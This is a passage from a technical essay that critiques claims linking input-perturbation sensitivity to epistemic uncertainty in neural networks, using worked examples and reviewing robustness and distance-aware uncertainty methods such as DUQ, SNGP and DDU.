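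The mismatch can be large in the model $y=wx$. If the trained weight is $w=2$, and its posterior and the input noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1, then uncertainty in the weight gives an output variance of $0.01x^2$, while input noise gives $2^2\times0.01=0.04$ at every input.

| Input $x$ | Variance from the parameter | Variance from input noise | Noise s.d. that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
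| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The two variances agree at $x=2$ by coincidence. At $x=10$, the parameter variance is 25 times the noise variance. A missing solution can't explain this gap, because every parameter change in this example has a matching input change. Approximation error can't explain it either, because the model is exactly linear in $w$ and in $x$ separately.

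A score with the wrong scale could still rank inputs correctly, which is all that AUROC requires. The ranking would be correct only if the parameter variance rose whenever $\lVert J_x\rVert$ rose. In the example, the noise variance is constant, so it cannot rank inputs. In other models, the ranking can be reversed. For $y=w\ln x$ with the same standard deviations, moving from $x=2$ to $x=10$ raises the parameter variance from about 0.005 to 0.053 but lowers the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.0004. As $x$ grows, the logarithm flattens, so input noise changes $y$ less, while an error in $w$ is multiplied by $\ln x$ and changes $y$ more.

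### The shape of the posterior

A posterior over a single parameter is trivially isotropic. For networks with more parameters, Proposition 3.1 states that the posterior is isotropic when data are unlimited. The proof relies on the posterior covariance and the noise covariance both shrinking to zero.

That isn't enough, because two distributions can both become narrow while keeping different shapes. Suppose a model has two parameters, and after $n$ examples their posterior variances are $1/n$ and $1/(100n)$. An isotropic Gaussian gives both the same variance, $\sigma^2$. Even with the best choice of $\sigma$, the KL divergence in Wang and Ji's Proposition 3.2 is about 1.6 nats. It stays the same for every $n$, because multiplying both covariances by the same number doesn't change the KL divergence. It doesn't change the total variation distance either.

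In general, let $A$ be the ordinary average of the eigenvalues of the negative Hessian of the log-posterior, and let $G$ be their geometric mean. These eigenvalues describe how tightly the data and prior fix each direction. For $d$ parameters, the smallest possible divergence is

$$\min_\sigma\ \mathrm{KL}=\frac d2\ln\frac AG,$$

which is zero only if all the eigenvalues are equal. Wang and Ji claim that the bound in Proposition 3.2 goes to zero as data accumulate, but this term doesn't.

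With unlimited data, the predictive variance goes to zero under both distributions, leaving almost no epistemic uncertainty at any input. But comparing inputs requires the ratio of their variances, and the isotropic ratios don't become correct as the variances shrink.

A better defense of isotropy starts from the opposite situation, in which the data leave most parameter directions undetermined. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, point out that the Hessian of a deep network usually has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. The prior dominates in the directions with near-zero eigenvalues. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, corresponds to a prior with the same variance in every direction, so the posterior is close to isotropic across those directions.

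Grünefeld and colleagues also argue that when the training data are unavailable, guessing a more detailed covariance can be worse than assuming an isotropic one. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and estimated the covariance from posts on one group of topics at a time, such as science or computing. Each estimate made the model look too certain about that group's topics. The ranking of test posts under the isotropic assumption was closer to the ranking from an estimate using all the topics (rank correlation 0.979) than the rankings from the single-group estimates were (0.920 to 0.962).

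They also compared the isotropic variance, which is proportional to $\lVert J_\theta\rVert^2$, with results from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that can explore the posterior of a small network in detail. On classification problems, rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On a curved regression problem, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace approximation, which uses the Hessian. As they enlarged a classifier, the correlation fell until there were about as many parameters as training examples, then rose, reaching 0.87 at about a million parameters.

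These results support isotropy as a rough assumption for large classifiers, but it may fail at familiar inputs if the few parameter directions that the data determine are the ones that matter there. In the model trained only at $(1,1)$, isotropic noise with the prior's variance of 1 gives a predictive variance of 2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, while the Laplace variance at $(1,1)$ is only 0.01. Grünefeld and colleagues also compute a parameter gradient rather than a response to input noise. Even with an isotropic posterior, one $\sigma$ would work for every input only if $\lVert J_\theta\rVert$ were always the same multiple of $\lVert J_x\rVert$.

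### Zero loss gradients and zero output gradients

Wang and Ji's other argument, Proposition 3.4, is that parameter gradients vanish at familiar inputs. Training looks for parameters at which the gradient of the total loss is zero, but the parameter variance is determined by the gradient of the output. The loss gradient at one example is the output gradient multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, so it can be zero when the output gradient isn't. For example, if $y=wx$ and every training output is exactly $2x$, then $w=2$ has no error and the loss gradient is zero, but the output gradient is still $J_\theta=x$.

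Wang and Ji avoid this difference by taking $f$ to be the log-probability of the observed label, which is the loss with its sign reversed. This choice conflicts with Proposition 3.1, whose proof uses the posterior covariance $|\mathcal{D}|^{-1}I(\theta^*)^{-1}$. The Fisher information matrix $I(\theta^*)$ averages products of log-probability gradients over inputs and labels. If these gradients were zero at every training input for every label that can occur there, the matrix would be zero and have no inverse, so the covariance would not exist.

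A well-trained classifier can still have a nonzero information matrix. Suppose 60% of identical inputs have label A and 40% have label B, and the classifier predicts exactly these probabilities. The derivative of the observed label's log-probability with respect to A's log-odds is 0.4 for label A and −0.6 for label B. The average derivative is $0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0$, so further training wouldn't change the log-odds on average. The information is the average squared derivative, $0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.36=0.24$.

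If every label is certain, the gradients can approach zero as the predicted probabilities approach 1. But a standard classifier reaches a probability of exactly 1 only with infinitely large logits, so training can keep improving the fit by enlarging the weights. There may then be no finite $\theta^*$ for the posterior to concentrate around, although Wang and Ji assume one in their proof of Proposition 3.1.

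The proof of Proposition 3.4 also has a gap. Wang and Ji argue that the gradient is zero at $x$, then treat its rate of change with $x$ as zero and infer that the gradient vanishes at all nearby inputs. But a function can be zero at a point and still change there, as $x-3$ does at $x=3$. Extending the result to nearby inputs would require a separate argument for each.

Proposition 3.5, which bounds the effect of parameter noise by the size of the gradients, survives in a better form. Wang and Ji's proof keeps only the first-order term of the KL divergence. That term is always zero, for the same reason that 0.4 and −0.6 averaged to zero above. The leading term is of second order, and for isotropic noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ it gives

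$$\mathbb{E}_{\Delta\theta}[\mathrm{KL}]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_c p(c\mid x,\theta^*)\left\lVert\frac{\partial\log p(c\mid x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta^*}\right\rVert^2.$$

This is an approximate equality, so it supports Wang and Ji's preferred method better than their own inequality does. That method also sums squared gradients, though it weights each class by the square root of its probability. But it measures the effect of isotropic parameter noise and does not support using input noise instead.

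### CUPID's matching parameter change

Xu and Fan rely on a special case of the exchange. Their Proposition 1 states that the largest output-preserving input change $\Delta x^*$ has a matching parameter change $\Delta\theta$. But $\Delta x^*$ moves the output by no more than the tolerance $\delta$, so $\Delta\theta=0$ matches it to within $\delta$ for every network and input. In this sense, the proposition holds even for an untrained network, so it can't link $\Delta x^*$ to what the network has learned.

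Xu and Fan construct a specific $\Delta\theta$ by rescaling the first-layer weights, but this can also be zero. For example, in the model $f=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ with $\theta_1=10$ and $\theta_2=0$, the output doesn't depend on $x_2$. If the input starts at $(1,1)$ and both coordinates can range from −50 to 50, the largest change that preserves the output moves $x_2$ to −50, a distance of 51. The rescaling formula multiplies this distance by $\theta_2$, so the matching parameter change is zero.

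In Xu and Fan's proof, any nonzero matching parameter change lies in the null space of $J_\theta$, so it adds nothing to the predictive variance $J_\theta\Sigma_\theta J_\theta^\top$. Epistemic uncertainty about a prediction comes from plausible parameter changes that alter the prediction, so the proposition matches $\Delta x^*$ with parameter changes that don't contribute to this uncertainty.

Proposition 2 has a similar problem. Xu and Fan borrow the claim that the parameter gradient is zero at familiar inputs, but apply it to the gradient of the network's output. If a network adds a bias to its output, the derivative with respect to that bias is 1 at every input, so the gradient is never zero. They also infer from the unchanged output that the gradient stays small at the far end of $\Delta x^*$. But in the linear example, the parameter gradient is $(x_1,x_2)$, which goes from $(1,1)$ to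 $(1,-50)$ along the output-preserving change, so its length grows from about 1.4 to about 50.

These objections concern the propositions, not the trained module. CUPID's score could still work for reasons that the propositions don't cover.

### What input noise can detect

Part of the exchange argument is correct. A dense first layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ computes $Wx+b$, so adding $\Delta x$ to the input has the same effect as adding $W\Delta x$ to the biases. This bias change works at every input, unlike the weight change discussed above. Input noise with covariance $\sigma^2I$ is therefore equivalent to bias noise with covariance $\sigma^2WW^\top$. Wang and Ji's score thus compares different parameter settings, but only the first-layer biases differ between them, and the experimenter chooses how widely those biases vary.

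Some of these parameter settings may be plausible. Suppose adding a particular $\Delta x$ to every training input barely changes the loss. Then the network with its biases shifted to reproduce $\Delta x$ fits the data about as well as the original, and it is a plausible alternative unless the prior rules it out. If the two networks make different predictions at a new input, the difference is evidence of epistemic uncertainty there.

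The test for plausibility is strict because the posterior depends on the total loss. If $\Delta x$ raises the average loss by only 0.001 nats per example, the total loss over 50,000 examples rises by 50 nats, which makes the shifted network about $e^{50}$ times less probable. Mi and colleagues call some perturbations tolerable because they don't reduce accuracy much, but these could easily fail this test.

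Sensitivity to the input also guarantees some sensitivity to the parameters. For a single output and a dense first layer,

$$\lVert J_\theta\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}\,\lVert J_x\rVert,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The reason is that both Jacobians contain the derivative of the output with respect to the first layer's sums. The first-layer part of $J_\theta$ multiplies this derivative by $x$, while $J_x$ multiplies it by $W$. If the posterior is roughly isotropic, a strong response to input noise therefore implies a substantial parameter variance, unless $x$ is small or $W$ is large.

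The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. A network can respond weakly to input noise and still have a large $J_\theta$, because of parameters in later layers or because $x$ is large. A weak response to input noise therefore can't show that epistemic uncertainty is low.

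## Whether a large harmless input change means knowledge or ignorance

In the appendix to their paper on CUPID, Xu and Fan treat a large output-preserving change as a sign of confidence. In the main text, however, they expect the largest feature changes for out-of-distribution inputs, which would make a large change a sign of ignorance.

### The ideal maximum and the trained module

These claims can both be true because they concern different quantities. The appendix is about the largest harmless change that any search could find at a given input, while the main text is about the change that the trained module actually makes. The module may change an unfamiliar feature a lot because training never constrained the module's behavior there, even if the largest harmless change at that input is small.

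Both claims can be true under this explanation, but the theory then doesn't explain the score. CUPID's score is the change in output, so a module that found the ideal maximum would give a score of at most $\delta$ to familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The score is informative only when the module fails to find a harmless change, and we can't determine when that happens from propositions about the ideal maximum.

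### A maximum with no limit

The ideal maximum is often infinite. To first order, the problem is to maximize $\lVert\Delta x\rVert$ subject to $\lVert J_x\Delta x\rVert\le\delta$. If a network has more inputs than outputs, $J_x$ always has a null direction, a vector $v\neq0$ with $J_xv=0$. The change $tv$ then satisfies the constraint for every $t$. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 input values and at most nine independent outputs, so every photograph has at least 3,063 independent null directions. An untrained network has them too, so their existence is not evidence of what the network has learned.

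The largest harmless change is finite only if there are at least as many independent outputs as inputs. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) analyze the linear case $f(x)=Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible square matrix. Let $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest factors by which $A$ stretches a vector, and let $\delta$ be the largest output change that counts as harmless. The largest harmless input change then has length $\delta/\sigma_{\min}$, while the robust radius is $\delta/\sigma_{\max}$. If $\sigma_{\min}=0.1$, $\sigma_{\max}=10$ and $\delta=1$, the largest harmless change has length 10 and the robust radius is 0.1. Reducing $\sigma_{\min}$ to 0.01 raises the largest harmless change to 100 but doesn't affect the radius.

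In a nonlinear network, a long step along a null direction may eventually change the output. The pixel range also limits the step. If each of 3,072 values must lie between 0 and 1, no change can be longer than about 55. Features inside the network have no such range. For medical images, Xu and Fan place CUPID after the last residual block of a ResNet-18 classifier. Only an average over image positions and a linear layer remain, so the class scores are exactly linear in the feature. With two classes, the probabilities depend on a single weighted sum of the feature values. These values can't be negative, but CUPID can raise one that favors the first class together with one that favors the second, without limit and without changing the probabilities.

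CUPID's training loss therefore has no minimum, because each extra unit of harmless distance lowers it by $\lambda_1$. How far the trained module moves a feature depends on the module's near-identity starting point, the length of training and $\lambda_1$. Xu and Fan tested three values of $\lambda_1$ on a network trained to detect glaucoma in eye photographs. The average AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution was 0.896 at $\lambda_1=0.001$ and 0.898 at 0.01, but 0.528 at 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.293 over three runs. On two sets of eye photographs from other sources, raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the AUROC by about 0.07. Removing the reward for distance lowered the AUROC by at most 0.04 on any of the three sets, so the score hardly depends on the maximization that the propositions describe.

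### A larger radius with more uncertainty

The robust radius is usually finite, but it can be larger where epistemic uncertainty is higher. Suppose a classifier gives class A the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-wx})$, and its trained weight is $w=1$. There is so little data that the posterior over $w$ is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. An input change counts as harmless if it changes $p$ by at most 0.01.

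| | $x=5$ | $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class A | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| Robust radius | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Posterior standard deviation of $wx$ | 5 | 10 |
| Plausible models that predict the other class | 16% | 16% |
| Mutual information | 0.44 bits | 0.53 bits |

Starting from $x=5$, the probability falls by 0.01 when $x$ drops to about 4.1. Starting from $x=10$, $x$ has to drop to about 4.6 for the same fall, so the radius is about six times as large. Raising $x$ never changes the probability by as much as 0.01, so the largest output-preserving change is infinite at both inputs.

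Meanwhile, the uncertainty about the weight matters more as $x$ grows. The posterior gives a 16% chance that $w$ is negative, and every model with a negative weight predicts the other class at every positive $x$. The mutual information also rises, because more of the models are almost certain of the class they predict at $x=10$. Adding input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the probability by about 0.0007 at $x=5$ and by about 0.000005 at $x=10$, so Wang and Ji's test would also rate $x=10$ as much safer.

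The radius is large at $x=10$ because the input is far from the decision boundary at zero. Epistemic uncertainty depends on what the data determine, and an input can be far from both the boundary and the data.

### Confidence far from the data

Something similar happens in ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the probability of some class toward 1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one the class scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually stays in one region, where every class score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising score and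 the others then keeps growing. If a network has two classes with scores of 2 and 1, for instance, the first class has a probability of 73%. If scaling the input by ten multiplies both scores by ten, that probability becomes 99.995%.

In that last region, the gap between the scores grows with distance while the input Jacobian of the scores stays the same, so the distance to the nearest decision boundary generally grows too, as in the logistic example. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range.

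Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show what changes when the weights are uncertain. For two classes and Gaussian weights, they approximate the confidence by applying the logistic function to $|z|$, where

$$z(x)=\frac{f(x,\theta^*)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,J_\theta\Sigma_\theta J_\theta^\top}}$$

and $f$ is the log-odds. Far from the data, both the log-odds and their standard deviation grow in proportion to the distance, so $z$ levels off and the confidence stays below 1. In the logistic example, the formula levels off at about 83%. The exact limit is 84%, the share of plausible models with a positive weight.

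Kristiadi and colleagues also tested this on pairs of similar CIFAR-10 classes, using random noise multiplied by 100 as the unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary network's confidence averaged 98.9% on the noise and 96.3% on real photographs. With a Laplace approximation for the last layer only, confidence on the noise fell to 50.6%, and the AUROC for detecting it rose from 0.11 to 0.995. It helped that they had tuned the prior to give low confidence on random noise. Treating only the last layer as uncertain wasn't enough on MNIST with all ten digits, where confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 was still 99.9%.

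Far from the training data, a network's output can be stable whether its confidence is high or low. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each class score is a weighted sum of terms that shrink rapidly with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so every class gets about the same probability and small input changes have no noticeable effect. The robust radius is large in both networks, but the ReLU network assigns almost all its probability to one class, while the RBF network spreads it evenly.

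Some training methods produce this stable uncertainty on purpose. Hein and colleagues train a classifier on equal numbers of real and noise images. They change each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel, looking for the version that the network classifies with the highest confidence, and train the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes for that version. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that becomes much more probable than the original classes far from the data. In both cases, a large harmless change around an unfamiliar input is a sign that training worked, not that the network knows the input.

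### Invariance to things that matter

Harmless changes can also be large around familiar inputs, and some of them ought to alter the answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) mainly uses an invertible network, which returns as many values as it receives and can run backward. The classifier uses 1,000 of these values as scores for the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored values from another and ran the network backward. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

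Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network had an error rate of 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network. They also found images with nearly matching scores for a non-invertible network, so the problem isn't limited to their design.

They attribute this to the usual training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using every feature relevant to the class. Suppose every goose in the training photographs has both a long neck and a beak. A network that uses only the neck can fit the data as well as one that uses only the beak. Changing the beak is then harmless for the first network but not for the second. If both networks are plausible, a picture with a goose's neck and no beak has high epistemic uncertainty, but the first network's insensitivity to the beak hides it.

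Balasubramanian and colleagues developed a way to find such changes in ordinary networks. They move a source image step by step toward a target image from another class. At each step, they remove the part of the movement along the loss gradient, since that part would change the confidence to first order. They then add a small correction to raise the confidence, and stop if it falls too far below its original value. In one example, they changed an image of a goose into what looks like a Scottish terrier, while a standard ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with very high confidence.

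They repeated this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five random targets each. The root-mean-square difference between the final images and their targets was only about 0.008, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. On the straight line from each source to its final image, ResNet-50's average confidence in the source class was 0.96, compared with 0.99 on the sources. So even a familiar photograph that the network classifies confidently can be harmlessly changed into a near-copy of an unrelated picture. The experiment didn't start from unfamiliar images, but their largest harmless changes could hardly be much larger, so the size of the largest harmless change would do little to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

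These final images are also fragile, because confidence in the source class drops rapidly if the image is moved slightly further along the same line. A very small further change can therefore be harmful even after a very large one was harmless.

Training a network to resist small input changes can make the problem worse. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence in the source class across triangles formed by a source image and two of its final images. It averaged 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.83 for one trained to resist small adversarial changes. In DeiT-S, a vision transformer, the same kind of training reduced it from 0.68 to 0.59. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained for robustness within a fixed distance are more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction.

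Even a proven radius can be too large. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite an MNIST classifier with proofs that changing every pixel by up to 0.4 could not produce a wrong prediction for 87% of test images. Other researchers altered digits within that limit until the network agreed with human judges only 60% of the time. The proofs assumed that the correct label stayed the same throughout the radius, but for many digits, changes within the radius altered the correct label.

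### Features that keep their distance

One response is to measure directly how far an input lies from the training data. Raw pixel distances are a poor guide, so researchers usually compare a network's features instead. This fails if the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Changing the familiar input into the unfamiliar one then leaves the features, and therefore the output, unchanged. On this view, a large harmless change reveals a defect that training should prevent.

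Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), learns a central point for each class in feature space and uses the distance to the nearest one as the uncertainty. To prevent collapse, they turn each distance into a closeness score $K_c$ between 0 and 1 and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\Big[\big\lVert\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_cK_c\big\rVert^2-1\Big]^2.$$

DUQ penalizes the network for responding too strongly or too weakly to the input. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, DUQ was certain only near the data. Without the penalty for weak responses, the results were much worse. An ensemble also did badly. It was uncertain only along the decision boundary, because its members differed too little elsewhere.

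But the penalty doesn't rule out collapse. It controls the length of only one gradient, so for a CIFAR-10 photograph it leaves the 3,071 directions perpendicular to that gradient unconstrained. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit this and call their explanation of why the penalty helps "speculative."

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, restrict the network's layers instead. Their method, SNGP, is for residual networks, in which a layer adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input. If $g$ can stretch differences by at most a factor $\alpha<1$, then

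$$(1-\alpha)\lVert\Delta x\rVert\ \le\ \lVert\Delta h\rVert\ \le\ (1+\alpha)\lVert\Delta x\rVert,$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in the layer's output. No two inputs to such a layer can then have the same output. They enforce the limit by spectral normalization, which caps how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector. The final layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows as features move away from those of the training data.

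The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha=0.5$, ten layers may multiply a distance by about 0.001 to 58. A network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features must also map some different inputs to the same features. Liu and colleagues define distance by meaningful differences between inputs, so a network could still preserve those distances while ignoring other differences.

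In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues simplify the approach further. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary residual classifier with spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian per class to the training features. Low density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the prediction indicates aleatoric uncertainty. When they trained on more of a dataset of digits, some of them ambiguous, the density rose and the entropy stayed about the same, as the definitions require. The density also separated those digits from pictures of clothing much better in a residual network with spectral normalization than in two other networks without it, where the densities overlapped.

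They then compared several methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC measures how well each method detects images of house numbers or photographs from CIFAR-100, which are more like the training images than the house numbers are.

| Method | Uncertainty score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Entropy of the prediction | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | Distance to nearest class center | 0.937 | 0.859 |
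| SNGP | Entropy of the prediction | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | Density of the features | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five | Mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 |

DDU matched or slightly beat the ensemble's mutual information with a single network. DUQ did worse than the ordinary network on both tests, and SNGP did better on only one, so discouraging feature collapse doesn't guarantee better detection.

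These methods are still in use. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) presents DUQ and DDU as ways to get good estimates of epistemic uncertainty from one network, and the software library *probly* (2026) includes both. According to the tutorial, both require changes to the model, so they don't suit someone who has only a trained network.

Distance from the data can also exaggerate uncertainty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a classifier with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which were both close to zero throughout training. The class depends only on $x_1$. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, the classifier should flag $x_2=1000$ as abnormal, but if it's the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so whether the harmless change in $x_2$ reflects knowledge or ignorance depends on what else we know about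 the problem.

### Where instability does indicate error

Defenders of input changes can reply that these failures occur far from the data or involve carefully constructed images. Near the data, distance from the decision boundary can be informative because the boundary's position is uncertain. The logistic example shows this if we add an offset $b$, so that the log-odds are $wx+b$. Suppose the trained offset is 0, with a posterior standard deviation of 1, independent of $w$. At $x=0.5$, about 33% of plausible models predict the other class. At $x=2$, the share is 19%, so a larger radius goes with less disagreement. But the share is still 16% at both $x=5$ and $x=10$, so the radius keeps growing while disagreement stays about the same.

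How well output variance tracks error also depends on the kind of input change. Xu and Fan measured how much the output of a photograph-sharpening network varied when they rotated the input. The Pearson correlation between this variance and the actual error was 0.47 to 0.49 on three sets of ordinary photographs, and 0.60 on brain scans, which are very unlike the training images. With random noise instead of rotations, the correlations were lower on every set, at 0.35 to 0.46. Rotation suits this task because the correct output rotates with the input.

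This is good evidence that instability can predict error, but not that it measures epistemic uncertainty. CUPID's aleatoric score correlated more strongly with error than rotation did on all three sets of ordinary photographs, and Xu and Fan conclude that aleatoric uncertainty dominates this task.

Natural changes were less useful for recognizing unfamiliar images. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) compared detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-100. Test-time augmentation detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.829 for an ensemble and 0.896 for DDU. For LSUN, which contains photographs of rooms and other scenes, the AUROCs were 0.850, 0.865 and 0.921, in the same order.

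## Where first-order approximations fail in nonlinear networks

The proofs that link input changes to parameter changes rely on first-order approximations, but the changes that the posterior allows may be too large for these approximations to be accurate. They can fail because the network's function curves, has kinks or saturates. Even where they hold, robustness to random noise and robustness to a deliberately chosen change depend on different properties of the Jacobian.

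### Curvature

For $f(x,w)=w^2x$ at $w=x=1$, the output changes at a rate of 2 as $w$ rises and at a rate of 1 as $x$ rises, so to first order a weight change $\Delta w$ has the same effect as an input change $\Delta x=2\Delta w$. But the weight change gives an output of $(1+\Delta w)^2=1+2\Delta w+(\Delta w)^2$, while the input change gives $1+2\Delta w$, so the outputs differ by $(\Delta w)^2$. For $\Delta w=0.1$ the difference is 0.01, about 5% of the output change caused by the weight change. For $\Delta w=1$ the outputs are 4 and 3, and the difference is a third of that change.

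A slightly larger input change, $2\Delta w+(\Delta w)^2$, would match exactly, but it isn't linear in $\Delta w$, so Gaussian input noise no longer matches Gaussian parameter noise. If $\Delta w$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, parameter noise gives an average output of 1.25 and a distribution with a long upper tail, while Gaussian input noise gives a symmetric distribution around 1.

For a single output, the second-order approximation is

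$$f(x+\Delta x,\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx f+J_x\Delta x+J_\theta\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\Delta x^\top H_{xx}\Delta x+\Delta x^\top H_{x\theta}\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top H_{\theta\theta}\Delta\theta,$$

where each $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives. In the example, $H_{xx}=0$ and the other two equal 2. If $x$ and $w$ both rise by 0.1, the first-order approximation gives 1.3. The mixed term adds 0.02 and the parameter term adds 0.01, which gives 1.33. The exact value is 1.331.

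The mixed term appears only when the input and the parameters change together, so a test that changes only one of them can't detect it. The joint variance formula also omits it, because the formula has only separate terms for input and parameter errors. Suppose $f=\theta x$, and $\theta$ and $x$ vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Both Jacobians are zero at the center, so the formula gives a variance of zero, but the actual variance is 1. All of this variance comes from the interaction, so we can't assign it to the input or the parameter alone.

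Curvature affects parameter changes even in networks that are piecewise linear in their inputs, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. In the two-layer network $w_2w_1x$ with every value at 1, raising both weights by 0.1 gives 1.21, while the first-order approximation gives 1.2. Adams and Venturi use leaky ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01. They describe the joint first-order approximation as exact as long as no unit switches between these two branches, which is true for input changes but not generally for changes to weights in more than one layer.

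First-order approximations can fail abruptly as perturbations grow. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, added random noise to the parameters of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly reduced its accuracy, but at 0.02 the network did no better than guessing. If the outputs had responded linearly, doubling the noise would have doubled their spread. A 1% chance of a rival class outscoring the correct one would then have risen to 12%, too small a rise to reduce the network to guessing. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the failure to the noise swamping the parameter values. The safe amount of noise probably depends on the network, since Wang and Ji chose far less parameter noise for their deeper classifier than for their CIFAR-10 one.

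Errors also accumulate when a network's output becomes its next input. Adams and Venturi began their forecasts of the chaotic Lorenz-63 system by using the first-order formula to carry a single mean and covariance forward. This overestimated the variance and became unstable around time 2, although by their criterion the system stays predictable until about time 5.1. Mixtures of 10 to 20 Gaussians hardly helped. Drawing new sample points at regular intervals solved the problem, because each point had its own Jacobian, so no single linear approximation had to cover the whole spread.

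### Kinks

For $f=\max(0,wx-1)$ at $w=1$ and $x=0.9$, $wx-1$ is −0.1, so the output and all its derivatives are zero. A first-order approximation therefore predicts no change, and adding second-order terms doesn't help. But raising $x$ by 0.2 gives an output of 0.1, and raising $w$ by 0.2 gives 0.08. On the other side of the kink, at $x=1.1$, the approximation overestimates the change. Lowering $x$ by 0.2 reduces the output by 0.1, while the derivative predicts 0.2.

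Near a kink, the result of a noise test depends heavily on the size of the noise. At $x=0.9$, input noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives an output standard deviation of about 0.004, because only 2% of the draws cross the kink. Doubling the noise raises the output's standard deviation to about 0.026, nearly seven times as much.

Suppose a network has 10,000 units, each with one kink, and the kinks' distances from the input are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The nearest kink is then about 0.0001 away. Noise of 0.008 per input value, the amount Wang and Ji used for CIFAR-10, would push about 32 units across their kinks on a typical draw. The first-order approximation would almost never be exact, but it could still be accurate because 99.7% of the units would stay on the same side. Adams and Venturi report that in earlier work, first-order approximations predicted the output's statistics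 well for fairly large input changes, even when units crossed their kinks.

### Saturation

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, the probability of one is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the logits. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $z=0$ but only 0.000045 at $z=10$. A first-order approximation at $z=10$ therefore predicts that $z$ must fall by about 11,000 to lower the probability by 0.5, when it actually needs to fall by only about 10.

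*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases a stability measure for language models on this kind of slope. It uses the Jacobian of the next-token probabilities with respect to the last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its logits. Dividing a tolerance of 1 by the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives a radius. To first order, moving the hidden state by no more than this radius can't change the probabilities by more than the tolerance. On one school mathematics problem, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with a radius of 8.2 when the prompt included worked examples. When the prompt had no examples but clarified the question and included an instruction to use algebra, the model answered incorrectly with a radius of 49,450.

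That radius is far too large. The wrong answer's token led the runner-up by 11.29 logits. If the runner-up had nearly all of the remaining probability, the reported radius implies that moving the hidden state one unit toward it would close the gap by about 1.14 logits. Moving it 10 units would make the two tokens equally likely, and moving it 11 would use up the tolerance. The first-order radius is more than 4,000 times that distance.

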